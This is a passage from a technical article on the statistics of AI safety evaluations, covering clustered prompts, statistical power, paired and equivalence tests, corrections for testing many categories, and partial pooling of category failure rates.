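*Please Reach Out* (2026) tests whether models refer people who disclose mental health symptoms to professional help. It rephrases each item from two standard questionnaires five times and calculates standard errors from 42 averages, one per symptom. If the rephrasings behaved independently, the averages would vary less and the standard error would shrink. The method therefore doesn't really assume a correlation of 1 within each symptom, which is the paper's reason for calling it conservative. It is too cautious only if these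 42 symptoms are the only ones of interest.

### How large the effect is in practice

The clearest measurements are in Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each grade-school math template. A small math model answered a pool of problems from 250 templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100-problem tests from this pool with a fixed mix of difficulty, varying only the number of templates, and compared each test's score with the score on the full pool.

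| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | How often an ordinary 95% interval contained the pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for templates. With only ten templates, the interval did not contain the pool score about half the time.

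Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. By the textbook formula, 100 problems from ten templates then give about as much information as 13 independent problems, and the standard deviation of the score should be 2.8 times as large as with 100 problems from 100 templates. The measured ratio was higher, about 3.5, because the 100-template tests used a large share of a limited pool of templates. Their scores therefore varied less than they would with the unlimited supply that the formula is based on. After Qiu allowed for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49, against 3.52 measured on questions not used in the estimate. With a fixed set of templates, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, so writing more variants would barely have helped.

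The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The repository typically explained only about 3% of the variance in the results of 129 publicly submitted systems. But even a small correlation matters when many tasks come from each repository. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks were about as informative as 26 random ones.

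The effect of clustering varies just as widely across other benchmarks. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions per rule, ρ was about 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions, and allowing for clusters raised its margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

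These are all capability tests. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, but the values of ρ may differ. Correlation could be very high if a disguise works regardless of the request it hides, and low if the model reacts mainly to the request itself. It also varies by model, with ρ mostly between 0.007 and 0.073 across the SWE-bench systems. Until someone measures ρ for a particular safety test, it makes sense to report results for several assumed values and to write items from as many separate ideas as possible.

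### Correcting the error bars

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the effect of clustering from the test's own results. The analyst subtracts the average score from each result, adds up these deviations within each cluster, and squares the totals:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

Clustered standard errors work well when there are many clusters. With only a few, the cluster totals can be similar by chance, which makes the standard error too small. If the evaluation finds no failures, every deviation is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too.

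Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items, in which each cluster had its own success rate scattered around an overall rate. Items within a cluster were often strongly correlated, as the settings imply a ρ above 0.59 in half of the simulations. On small tests, intervals from clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that estimated the overall rate and the spread between clusters together had the right coverage at every size. The comparison favored that model somewhat, since its priors matched the distributions that generated the data. When they changed those distributions, Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as intervals based on a normal approximation.

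Qiu proposes taking ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). With ten math templates, a ρ estimated from 15 other questions raised coverage from about 54% to 93%, while resampling whole templates from the test itself reached only 85%. The gap was larger on SWE-bench. Widening the interval with ρ from ten earlier submissions gave 94% to 95% coverage, while resampling repositories gave 53% with two repositories and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

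The correction failed on a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten templates, coverage was only 76%. Safety testers use the same kind of score when they check whether any of several attempts gets a harmful response. Estimates of ρ were also unreliable when they came from few questions. With six questions, the predicted increase in the standard deviation ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high.

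A good fit can also mislead about the cause of the extra variation. On MATH-500, Qiu treated combinations of subject and difficulty as clusters, and the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well. But that variation disappeared once every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, so it came from changes in the mix rather than from shared sources. A safety test with a fixed number of items per category already avoids this problem.

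Qiu's results don't show that a ρ measured on one model holds for another. This is the hardest limit for a safety team, because ρ can't be estimated from a new model with no failures. The team would have to use an estimate from older, less safe models and hope that it still applies.

### Finding clusters that nobody recorded

Many tests don't record which items share a template or an author. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding clusters from the text. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering program groups them. The method tries many possible numbers of clusters, gives more weight to those that fit the models' results, and averages the success rate over clusters.

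The new method was tested on four sets of attack prompts from the vulnerability scanner Garak, with 36 to 64 prompts in each set. One set asks the model to repeat a word forever, and another hides an instruction inside text to be translated. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, and the new method reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. Both models were small, with 2.8 billion parameters, but these prompts are closer to safety testing than math templates are.

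The intervals from this method can understate uncertainty. For one model and attack, the naive interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, while the clustered one was 24% to 28%. Correcting for related prompts normally widens an interval, but this one narrowed because the method assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate and averages only over the clusters already in the test. It therefore leaves out the uncertainty about attacks that nobody has written yet, which safety teams usually want to know about. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to whether two prompts exploit the same weakness.

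### New items and repeated samples

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response once and a harmful one the next time. Testers can collect several responses to each item, which is much cheaper than writing new items. If item *i* has failure probability *x*ᵢ and the model answers each of *n* items *k* times, the variance of the measured failure rate is

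between-item variance/*n* + within-item variance/(*nk*)

The between-item variance is the variance of the *x*ᵢ, and the within-item variance is the average of *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ). More responses per item reduce only the within-item variance. In Miller's example, with the *x*ᵢ spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second response per item cuts the total variance by a third, and further responses can never cut it by more than two thirds in all. Doubling the number of items cuts the total variance in half.

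Two hypothetical models, each with a 1% failure rate, show the extremes. Model A always fails on 1% of the items that specialists could write and never fails on the rest. Model B has a 1% chance of failing on any item. With one response to each of 300 items, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.57 percentage points for both models. With ten responses per item, the standard error stays at 0.57 for A but falls to 0.18 for B, the same as with one response to each of 3,000 items.

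Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set carried as much information as 407 independent answers. Repeating the prompts more times could not have raised that number above about 465 (120 ÷ 0.258). Miller warns against computing a standard error as if all such answers were independent.

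*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows that one response per prompt is best when new prompts take no effort to write and the total number of responses is fixed. It shows this for its own measure, whose variance has the same two parts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions and then for new wordings. Specialist safety items take experts' time to write, so repeating them is still worthwhile once that time runs out.

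Miller advises against lowering a model's *temperature* (the setting that controls how random its responses are) just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between items. Turning off the randomness can also hide failures, since a prompt that gets a harmful response one time in ten would probably look safe in every run.

When a test samples several responses to each prompt, the share of prompts that get a harmful response can differ from the share of responses that are harmful. In Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) got a harmful response. Each prompt was sampled five times, for 1,640 responses in all. If only those four prompts produced harmful responses, the rate per response could be from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%). The model card, Anthropic's published description of the model, notes that about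 half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were bad but, as Kaur points out, doesn't give the total number of harmful responses. The rate per response is the one that matters for a user who asks once, while the rate per prompt is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

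## Detecting a difference between two models

Developers often use a safety evaluation to check whether a new model fails less often than the one it will replace. Suppose the old model's true failure rate is 1% and the new model's is 0.5%. If each model answers its own set of 300 independent items, then in about a third of such tests the new model will, by chance, fail at least as many items as the old one.

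### Power and the smallest detectable difference

A statistical comparison starts from the *null hypothesis* that both models have the same failure rate. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value falls below the *significance level*, usually 5%, testers call the difference significant. Testers would therefore find a significant difference in about 5% of tests of two models with the same failure rate. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and testers usually aim for 80%. The *smallest detectable difference* is the smallest real difference that a test would detect with that power.

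If each model answers *n* items of its own, the difference between their observed failure rates has a standard error of

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*)

In a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, the observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only half the time. Reaching 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the number of items per model:

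*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this comes to about 4,670 items per model. A one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and requires 3,679 items per model. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, a two-sided test requires about 47,000.

With 300 items per model, a two-sided test has, by exact calculation, a 9% chance of detecting the fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and a one-sided test has a 16% chance. If the old model fails 10% of the time, the new model's failure rate has to be about 4.2% or lower for a two-sided test of this size to have 80% power. If the old model fails 1% of the time, no improvement is large enough to give 80% power, because even a new model that never fails would produce a significant difference in only 35% of tests.

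### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated the power of eight published suites to detect a halved failure rate, using a one-sided test and 8,000 simulated comparisons per case. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, power was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 items, and 22.6% for AdvBench, which has 520. The lowest power was 14.9%, for a suite of 250 items, and the highest was 59.3%, for one of 2,100. Half the suites had enough power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%, which requires about 430 items per model.

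Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, so these percentages differ only because the suites have different numbers of items. The suites also measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test for unnecessary refusals, while the largest, SafetyBench, has multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur notes that a suite can be too small to compare two models but still large enough to put a useful upper bound on one model's failure rate.

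The audit's simulations also treat the two models' results as independent, but in practice both models usually answer the same items, and testers can use that overlap.

### Comparing models on the same items

Some items are hard for almost every model. If two models tend to fail the same ones, much of the luck in choosing the items affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends a *paired* analysis, which computes the difference on each item first and then its standard error. With *r* for the correlation between the two models' results, that standard error is

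SE(paired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B))

Miller calls the gain in precision from pairing "free" because it requires no extra items. In one of Miller's examples, the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Miller says that pairing reduces the variance by a third in this case, but the paper's formula gives a reduction of half.

On the Fortress leaderboard, GPT 6.2 Astra scores 13.43 ± 1.35 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 15.60 ± 1.92. If these are 95% margins, the difference of 2.17 has a margin of 2.35 when the scores are treated as independent, so it is not quite statistically significant. But both models were tested on the same prompts, so their scores can be compared prompt by prompt. In that paired comparison, the difference would be significant if the correlation between the two models' scores were above about 0.15.

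For items graded simply safe or unsafe, the usual paired method is *McNemar's exact test*. Items that both models pass, or both fail, say nothing about which model is safer, so the test drops them. If the models are equally safe, each remaining disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. With *d* disagreements, of which the smaller group has *c*, the two-sided p-value is

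2 × Σ (from *k* = 0 to *c*) C(*d*, *k*) / 2^*d*

Five disagreements that all favor the same model give a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.063, and six give 0.031. A significant result at the 0.05 level therefore takes at least six disagreements, however many items the test contains, and six are enough only if they all favor the same model. A developer checking only whether an update made a model worse can use the one-sided version proposed in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), for which five are enough if they all favor the old model.

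A difference on a 20-item test may or may not be statistically significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight of the old method's errors and introduces one, for a p-value of 0.039. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed cases with one prompt and 18 with another. It rejected four cases only with the second prompt and one only with the first, so the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

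Suppose that in the running example the old model fails 20 of the 300 items and the new one fails 10. Both models fail 7 of the same items, so the old model alone fails 13 and the new model alone fails 3. A paired test on these 16 disagreements gives a p-value of 0.021. An unpaired test on the totals gives 0.061, which is not significant. If the observed rates were the true rates, the paired test would have 66% power and the unpaired test 47%.

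Pairing helps much less when failures are rare:

| True failure rates, old and new model | Unpaired test, 300 separate items per model | McNemar's exact test, 300 shared items |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% and 3.3%, as in the example | 47% | 66% |
| 1% and 0% | 35% | 8% |
| 1% and 0.5% | 9% | 0.4% to 2% |

In the bottom row, the models would disagree on 1.5 to 4.5 items on average, depending on how much their failures overlap, but McNemar's exact test needs at least six disagreements to find a significant difference. The unpaired test has more power here because it uses a bell-curve approximation, under which four failures against none is significant. With so few failures, the false-alarm rate of McNemar's exact test is far below the nominal 5%.

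Bowyer and colleagues found that Fisher's exact test, the unpaired counterpart, is similarly conservative, but that intervals based on the normal distribution contain the true difference too rarely on small evaluations. The researchers recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results, whose intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should at every evaluation size tested.

Pairing can help again on larger tests. If the old model also fails every item that the new model fails, McNemar's test needs about 1,580 shared items to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, a third of the number needed without pairing. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed.

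Related items cause the same problem here as for a single failure rate, and Miller gives a clustered version of the paired standard error to account for them. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of whether agents behave less safely in languages other than English, bases its main conclusions on an analysis that accounts for clusters and reports McNemar tests only as a secondary check.

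A paired test also requires each model's result on each item, and developers often publish only totals. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and had to use an unpaired test because only totals were available. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. A paired test might have detected a difference in some of these pairs.

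### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

If one model fails twice as often as another, a test with 9% power to detect that difference will find no significant difference about nine times out of ten. Treating that result as proof that the models are equally safe would reward developers for running small tests.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mistake by giving a 95% interval for every result. It presents a way of training models to resist attacks spread over several messages. On 537 conversations from human attackers, one version responded safely 75.2% ± 3.6 of the time, against 70.9% ± 3.8 for the closest rival method. Because the intervals overlap, Ma and colleagues describe the two as not separated on that test, without claiming that they are equally good.

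However, requiring that the two intervals not overlap is stricter than requiring a significant difference. These intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 7.4 points, while a gap of 5.3 points would be significant in an unpaired test. The observed gap of 4.3 points is smaller than both, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 10 points, so the rival could be anywhere from slightly better to much worse. The gap, which amounts to 23 of the 537 conversations, might still be significant in a paired test. That would require the two models to disagree on no more than about 125 conversations, whereas they would disagree on about 212 if their results were unrelated.

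Showing that two models are about equally safe requires a different null hypothesis. In an *equivalence test*, the tester chooses a margin *m*, and the null hypothesis is that the failure rates differ by at least *m*. Rejecting it at the 5% level requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to lie between −*m* and +*m*. A *non-inferiority test* checks only whether the new model is worse by *m* or more, which is usually what matters before a release. In both cases, a small test produces a wide interval and fails to show safety, so the burden of proof falls on the developer.

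The number of items depends on how often the two models disagree. If they are in truth equally safe and disagree on a share *d* of items, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *d* / *m*²

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this formula to models that developers have compressed to make them cheaper to run. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 math problems, yet they disagreed on 17.7% of them. Showing equivalence within 2 points would take about 3,780 problems, because the test has to rule out a larger difference in either direction. Singh calculates 2,730, which is the right number for a non-inferiority test, where only one direction has to be ruled out.

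Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None was based on a numerical margin set in advance, and none came with the item-level results needed to check it. Without item-level results in a safety report, readers couldn't see that an update had fixed ten failures and introduced ten new ones, perhaps in a worse category.

The margin should be set in advance, because anyone who has seen the result can pick one just wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data, so it claims only to rule out effects larger than those margins, not to show equivalence.

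*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether "scaffolds", programs that guide a model through extra steps, change its safety scores. Gringras registered 2 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter. Across six models and four benchmarks, a scaffold that lets the model reason and call tools in a loop lowered the average score by 0.8 points. With about 60,000 graded responses in the study, this drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the scores were also equivalent within the 2-point margin. The effect is therefore probably real but too small to matter by that standard.

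Averages can still hide large changes. Another scaffold, which splits each task into parts, lowered the average by 7.3 points. On items that test whether a model merely agrees with the user, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

A margin of 2 points is reasonable when models fail 10% or 30% of the time, but it is far too wide for rare failures. In the running example, if two models disagree on 2% of items, 300 items are just enough to show with 80% power that the new model is less than 2 points worse. But if the old model fails 1% of the time, a new model could fail almost three times as often and still be within that margin. A margin of half a point would require about 4,950 items at the same rate of disagreement. For severe harms it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the old model's failure rate, although few expert-built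 tests would have enough items to use such a margin.

If neither model fails any of the 300 items, the 0.99% upper bound on the new model's failure rate also limits how much worse it can be than the old model. This bound rules out an increase of one percentage point, but not of half a point.

### Why significant differences are often exaggerated

Low power also distorts the differences that reach significance. In the earlier unpaired comparison, with true failure rates of 1% and 0.5% and 300 items per model, the true difference is 0.5 percentage points, or 1.5 items. The smallest significant result is four failures against none, a difference of 1.33 points, so every significant improvement is at least 2.7 times as large as the true one. The average significant improvement is 1.7 points, or 3.4 times as large. About one significant result in 28 wrongly makes the old model look safer.

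McNemar's test makes the exaggeration worse, because a significant result needs at least six disagreements, and six out of 300 is a difference of 2 points, four times the true difference. With 4,670 items per model and 80% power, significant results overstate the difference by only about 13% on average.

This matters most when developers or researchers run many small tests and publicize the significant results. If a developer reports that new training cut failures from four to zero, the improvement may be real, but repeating the test with new items will probably show a much smaller one. Publishing the interval for the difference helps. For four failures against none, it runs from almost no improvement to more than 2 points. Collecting several responses to each item can also raise power. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten roughly halves the smallest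 detectable difference.

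## What can be said about a category with ten items

Safety teams use category results to decide which safeguards need work. In the running example they have ten items per category. If a model passes all ten, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that category is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%

If a model passes all 300 items, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its overall failure rate is 0.99%. A model that fails 10% of the time in one category has a 35% chance of passing all ten items in it (0.9¹⁰), so a serious weakness can easily go unnoticed.

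| Failures in ten items | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% to 76% |

Even a large difference between two categories may be due to chance. If one category has three failures in ten items and another has none in ten, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21. The first category would need at least five failures for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level.

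The categories in SkillSafetyBench are even smaller, with four to seven cases each. Seeing no failures in five cases is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Jin and colleagues ran 60 of these cases, two from each category, three times each, and the number of successful attacks changed between runs in 14 of the 30 categories. They don't see this as pervasive instability, but they treat category results as "observed-pattern diagnostics" rather than precise rankings, and they publish the counts with their denominators.

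### The weakest category is often a chance result

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% in every category, so that no category is weaker than another. The chance that a particular category shows two or more failures is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 8.6%

If the true failure rate is 5% in each of 30 ten-item categories, the chance that at least one category has two or more failures is 1 − (1 − 0.086)³⁰, or 93%. On average, 18 categories would have no failures, nine or ten would have one, and two or three would have more. The developer would usually find a "weakest category" with an observed failure rate of at least 20%, four times the true rate.

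Researchers in other fields identified this problem decades ago. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026), a study of runway safety incidents, cites a 1996 analysis in which Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter showed that sampling error dominates league tables of institutions when the counts are small. They wanted such tables to show the uncertainty in each rank.

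Chance also makes repairs look more effective than they are. If the developer retrains the model on its weakest category and tests it with ten new items, the expected result is an average of 0.5 failures even if the training did nothing, because the true rate was 5% all along. On average, the observed rate would fall by three quarters. Road engineers have the same problem when they rebuild the junctions with the most accidents, and they correct for it by combining each junction's own count with the rate expected for junctions of its kind.

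### Correcting for many tests

One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each category. Suppose the tester decides in advance that 5% is the highest acceptable failure rate and tests each category against it. Three failures in ten give a one-sided p-value of 0.0115, and four give 0.0010, so three are enough to flag a category at the usual 5% significance level. But if all 30 categories have a true failure rate of 5%, the chance of flagging at least one is 29%. Because failure counts are whole numbers, each test is stricter than its nominal level. If each test wrongly flagged a category exactly 5% of the time, the chance would be 79%.

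The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 categories the threshold becomes 0.05/30, or 0.0017, so a category needs four failures. The chance of any false alarm falls to 3%, but the test also misses more of the categories that really are bad:

| True failure rate of a bad category | Chance of flagging it, no correction | Chance of flagging it, Bonferroni |
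|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 12% |
| 30% | 62% | 35% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% |

*Holm's method* gives the same protection and is never stricter. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/30, the second with 0.05/29 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This hardly helps in our example, because a category with three failures could meet its threshold only after 26 other categories had met theirs.

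The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories. It accepts a few false alarms in return for more power. The tester compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/30, finds the largest *k* that passes, and flags that category and all those with smaller p-values. Three failures are enough to flag a category if at least seven categories have three or more. The method therefore suits a model with many weaknesses, but if only one category is bad, that category still needs four failures to be flagged.

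The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change which results count as significant. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small language model, Minerva-7B, in twelve categories, most of them with ten pairs of prompts. Four categories were significant before correction, and two remained significant after Holm's correction. The copyright category lost significance because its individual scores varied so much, even though its average score was about three times as far from zero as that of either remaining category. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) studied methods for finding bias against particular combinations of personal attributes, using some datasets with biases planted in advance. Holm's method flagged almost the same combinations as Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted biases, but a much larger share of its flags were wrong.

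A tester can avoid much of the loss in statistical power by making fewer comparisons. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which examines whether agents that behave safely in text also do so when they use tools, applied Bonferroni's correction to its 18 planned comparisons, and 16 remained significant. It reports uncorrected breakdowns by topic and labels them exploratory. A safety team could likewise name three severe categories before the test. The threshold for each would be 0.05/3, or 0.017, and three failures would again be enough to meet it.

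### Partial pooling

A correction for multiple comparisons makes the tester more cautious about an observed rate of 30% but leaves the estimate at 30%. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the estimate should change. Their example is a program for premature babies at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with a false-discovery-rate correction and at five with Bonferroni's. They object that all these methods guard against finding an effect where the true effect is exactly zero, when hardly anyone believes it is exactly zero. They worry instead about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong.

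Their alternative is *partial pooling*, which estimates each group partly from its own data and partly from the data of all the others. It is a compromise between treating the groups as identical and treating them as unrelated. Bowyer and colleagues argue that testers should treat the sub-tasks of a large benchmark separately, since their results don't come from a single distribution. Partial pooling allows for different distributions, but it requires assuming that the differences follow a pattern.

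For failure counts, the simplest version is the beta-binomial model, with categories in place of the templates considered earlier. Each category's true failure rate comes from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution shared by all categories. After *x* failures in *n* items, the estimate for a category is

(*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 49. The prior then has a mean of 2% and counts as much as 50 earlier items with one failure. A category with 0 failures in 10 gets an estimate of 1/60, or 1.7%, and one with 3 in 10 gets 4/60, or 6.7%. The same formula written as a weighted average is

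[*n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)] × *x*/*n* + [(*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)] × *a*/(*a* + *b*)

With these numbers, a category's own result gets one sixth of the weight and the shared mean gets five sixths. The 95% upper bound for a category without failures drops from 26% to 5%. The whole drop comes from the prior, because the ten items are the same.

*PEBS* (2026), which applies partial pooling to the people who rate AI responses, gives the general rule for the weight on a group's own result:

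weight = τ² / (τ² + *V*)

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups and *V* is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. The rule gives the same weight as the beta-binomial model if *V* is the average sampling variance under the prior. Computing *V* from each category's observed rate would be a mistake, since a category without failures would then have a *V* of zero, and its estimate would stay at exactly 0%.

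### Learning the prior from the other categories

Nobody has to guess *a* and *b*, because the categories themselves contain information about them. The overall failure rate μ estimates the prior's mean. The spread of the counts estimates its strength, since the variance of a category's count is

*n* × μ(1 − μ) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], with ρ = 1/(*a* + *b* + 1)

This ρ is the intraclass correlation again, with categories as the clusters. If the counts vary no more than chance predicts, ρ is zero and the estimate for every category is the overall rate. The more the counts vary beyond that, the more weight each category's own result gets in its estimate.

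Suppose one category has three failures, six have one each and 23 have none. That is nine failures in 300 items, or 3%. The variance of the counts is 0.424, compared with 0.291 expected by chance, which gives a ρ of 0.051 and an *a* + *b* of about 19. The estimated failure rate is then 12% for the category with three failures, 5% for those with one and 2% for those with none.

But 30 categories are few for estimating how much their failure rates differ. If every category had the same 2% failure rate, the observed variance of the failure counts would still typically differ from its expected value by almost half that value. A Beta(1, 49) prior would raise the expected variance by only 18%, so the test can't reliably distinguish that prior from a single shared failure rate.

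A full *hierarchical model* includes this uncertainty by giving *a* and *b* prior distributions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) does this for 16 image models on 19 tasks. Its intervals for the average score were nearly the same as those from resampling the results, as expected with at least 711 test images per task. In a simulated example with only 200 questions in one task, the hierarchical model correctly showed that model B was better, while resampling did not. However, the prior for B carried as much weight as 4,000 questions and had a mean of 52.5%, compared with 50% for A, so it already favored B.

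The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a software package for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and can nest items within subdomains, subdomains within domains, and domains within AI models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who introduced the package, write that such hierarchical models stay stable with fewer than 20 data points per group. They also argue that the results need no correction for multiple comparisons, because a single model estimates all the rates together.

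Their examples don't test the claim about small groups on categories with ten different items. Two of them use benchmarks with between 257 and 3,498 questions. The third has little data per task, but that data consists of ten attempts at each of 165 tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared methods on similar data and found that the hierarchical estimates of one effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling whole clusters. That is useful, but an estimate that depends heavily on an average will be stable whether or not it is accurate.

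Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With ten items, this criterion is far too easy to meet, because two models that both pass all ten have identical intervals even if one has a true failure rate of 20%.

A hierarchical model can also predict the rate for a category that the test left out, by drawing it from the shared distribution. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used a hierarchical model because few participants finished the laboratory tasks. For the core tasks, it estimated that people with a language model were 1.32 times as likely to succeed as people without one, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a similar task outside the study, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even after pooling, the data were compatible with effects from a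 moderate disadvantage to a doubling of the chance of success.

Mixed models, which NIST recommends that evaluators add to their methods, pool information in a similar way. They gave tighter intervals than simple averages but rest on more assumptions, only some of which can be checked against the data. Some testers prefer to avoid priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a toolkit of non-Bayesian methods for small evaluations, although it acknowledges that one of its recommendations favors a Bayesian approach.

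### How pooling can hide the one bad category

Partial pooling assumes that categories are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect one to differ from the rest in a particular direction. This is doubtful for safety categories. A developer may have spent months training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and hardly any time on stalking. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that average safety scores differed by 0.55 between self-harm and the privacy and impersonation category, but by 0.03 between self-harm and copyright.

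If one category has no working safeguard, results from the other 29 are weak evidence about it, yet they pull its estimate down. Under the Beta(1, 49) prior, a category in which the model fails all ten items gets an estimate of 11/60, or 18%. The priors in the HiBayES examples could lower the estimate even more, because they use a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between domains in log-odds. With a spread of 0.1 around an average failure rate of 5%, nearly all categories lie between about 4% and 6%, and five failures in ten items raise a category's estimate to only 5.2%. Luettgau and colleagues had enough questions to override the prior, with scores of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, which would expose the problem. A tester who skipped that check and copied the settings for a category of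 ten items would miss almost any weakness in that category.

Even with a well-chosen prior, pooling can make the estimate for the worst category less accurate, and that is the category a safety team cares about most. Suppose 29 categories have a true rate of 2% and the thirtieth has a true rate of 30%. The Beta(1, 49) prior cuts the typical error for each of the 29 from 4.4 percentage points to 0.7, but raises it for the thirtieth from 14 points to 23. The total squared error over all categories still falls by about a quarter, so pooling succeeds by the usual statistical standard.

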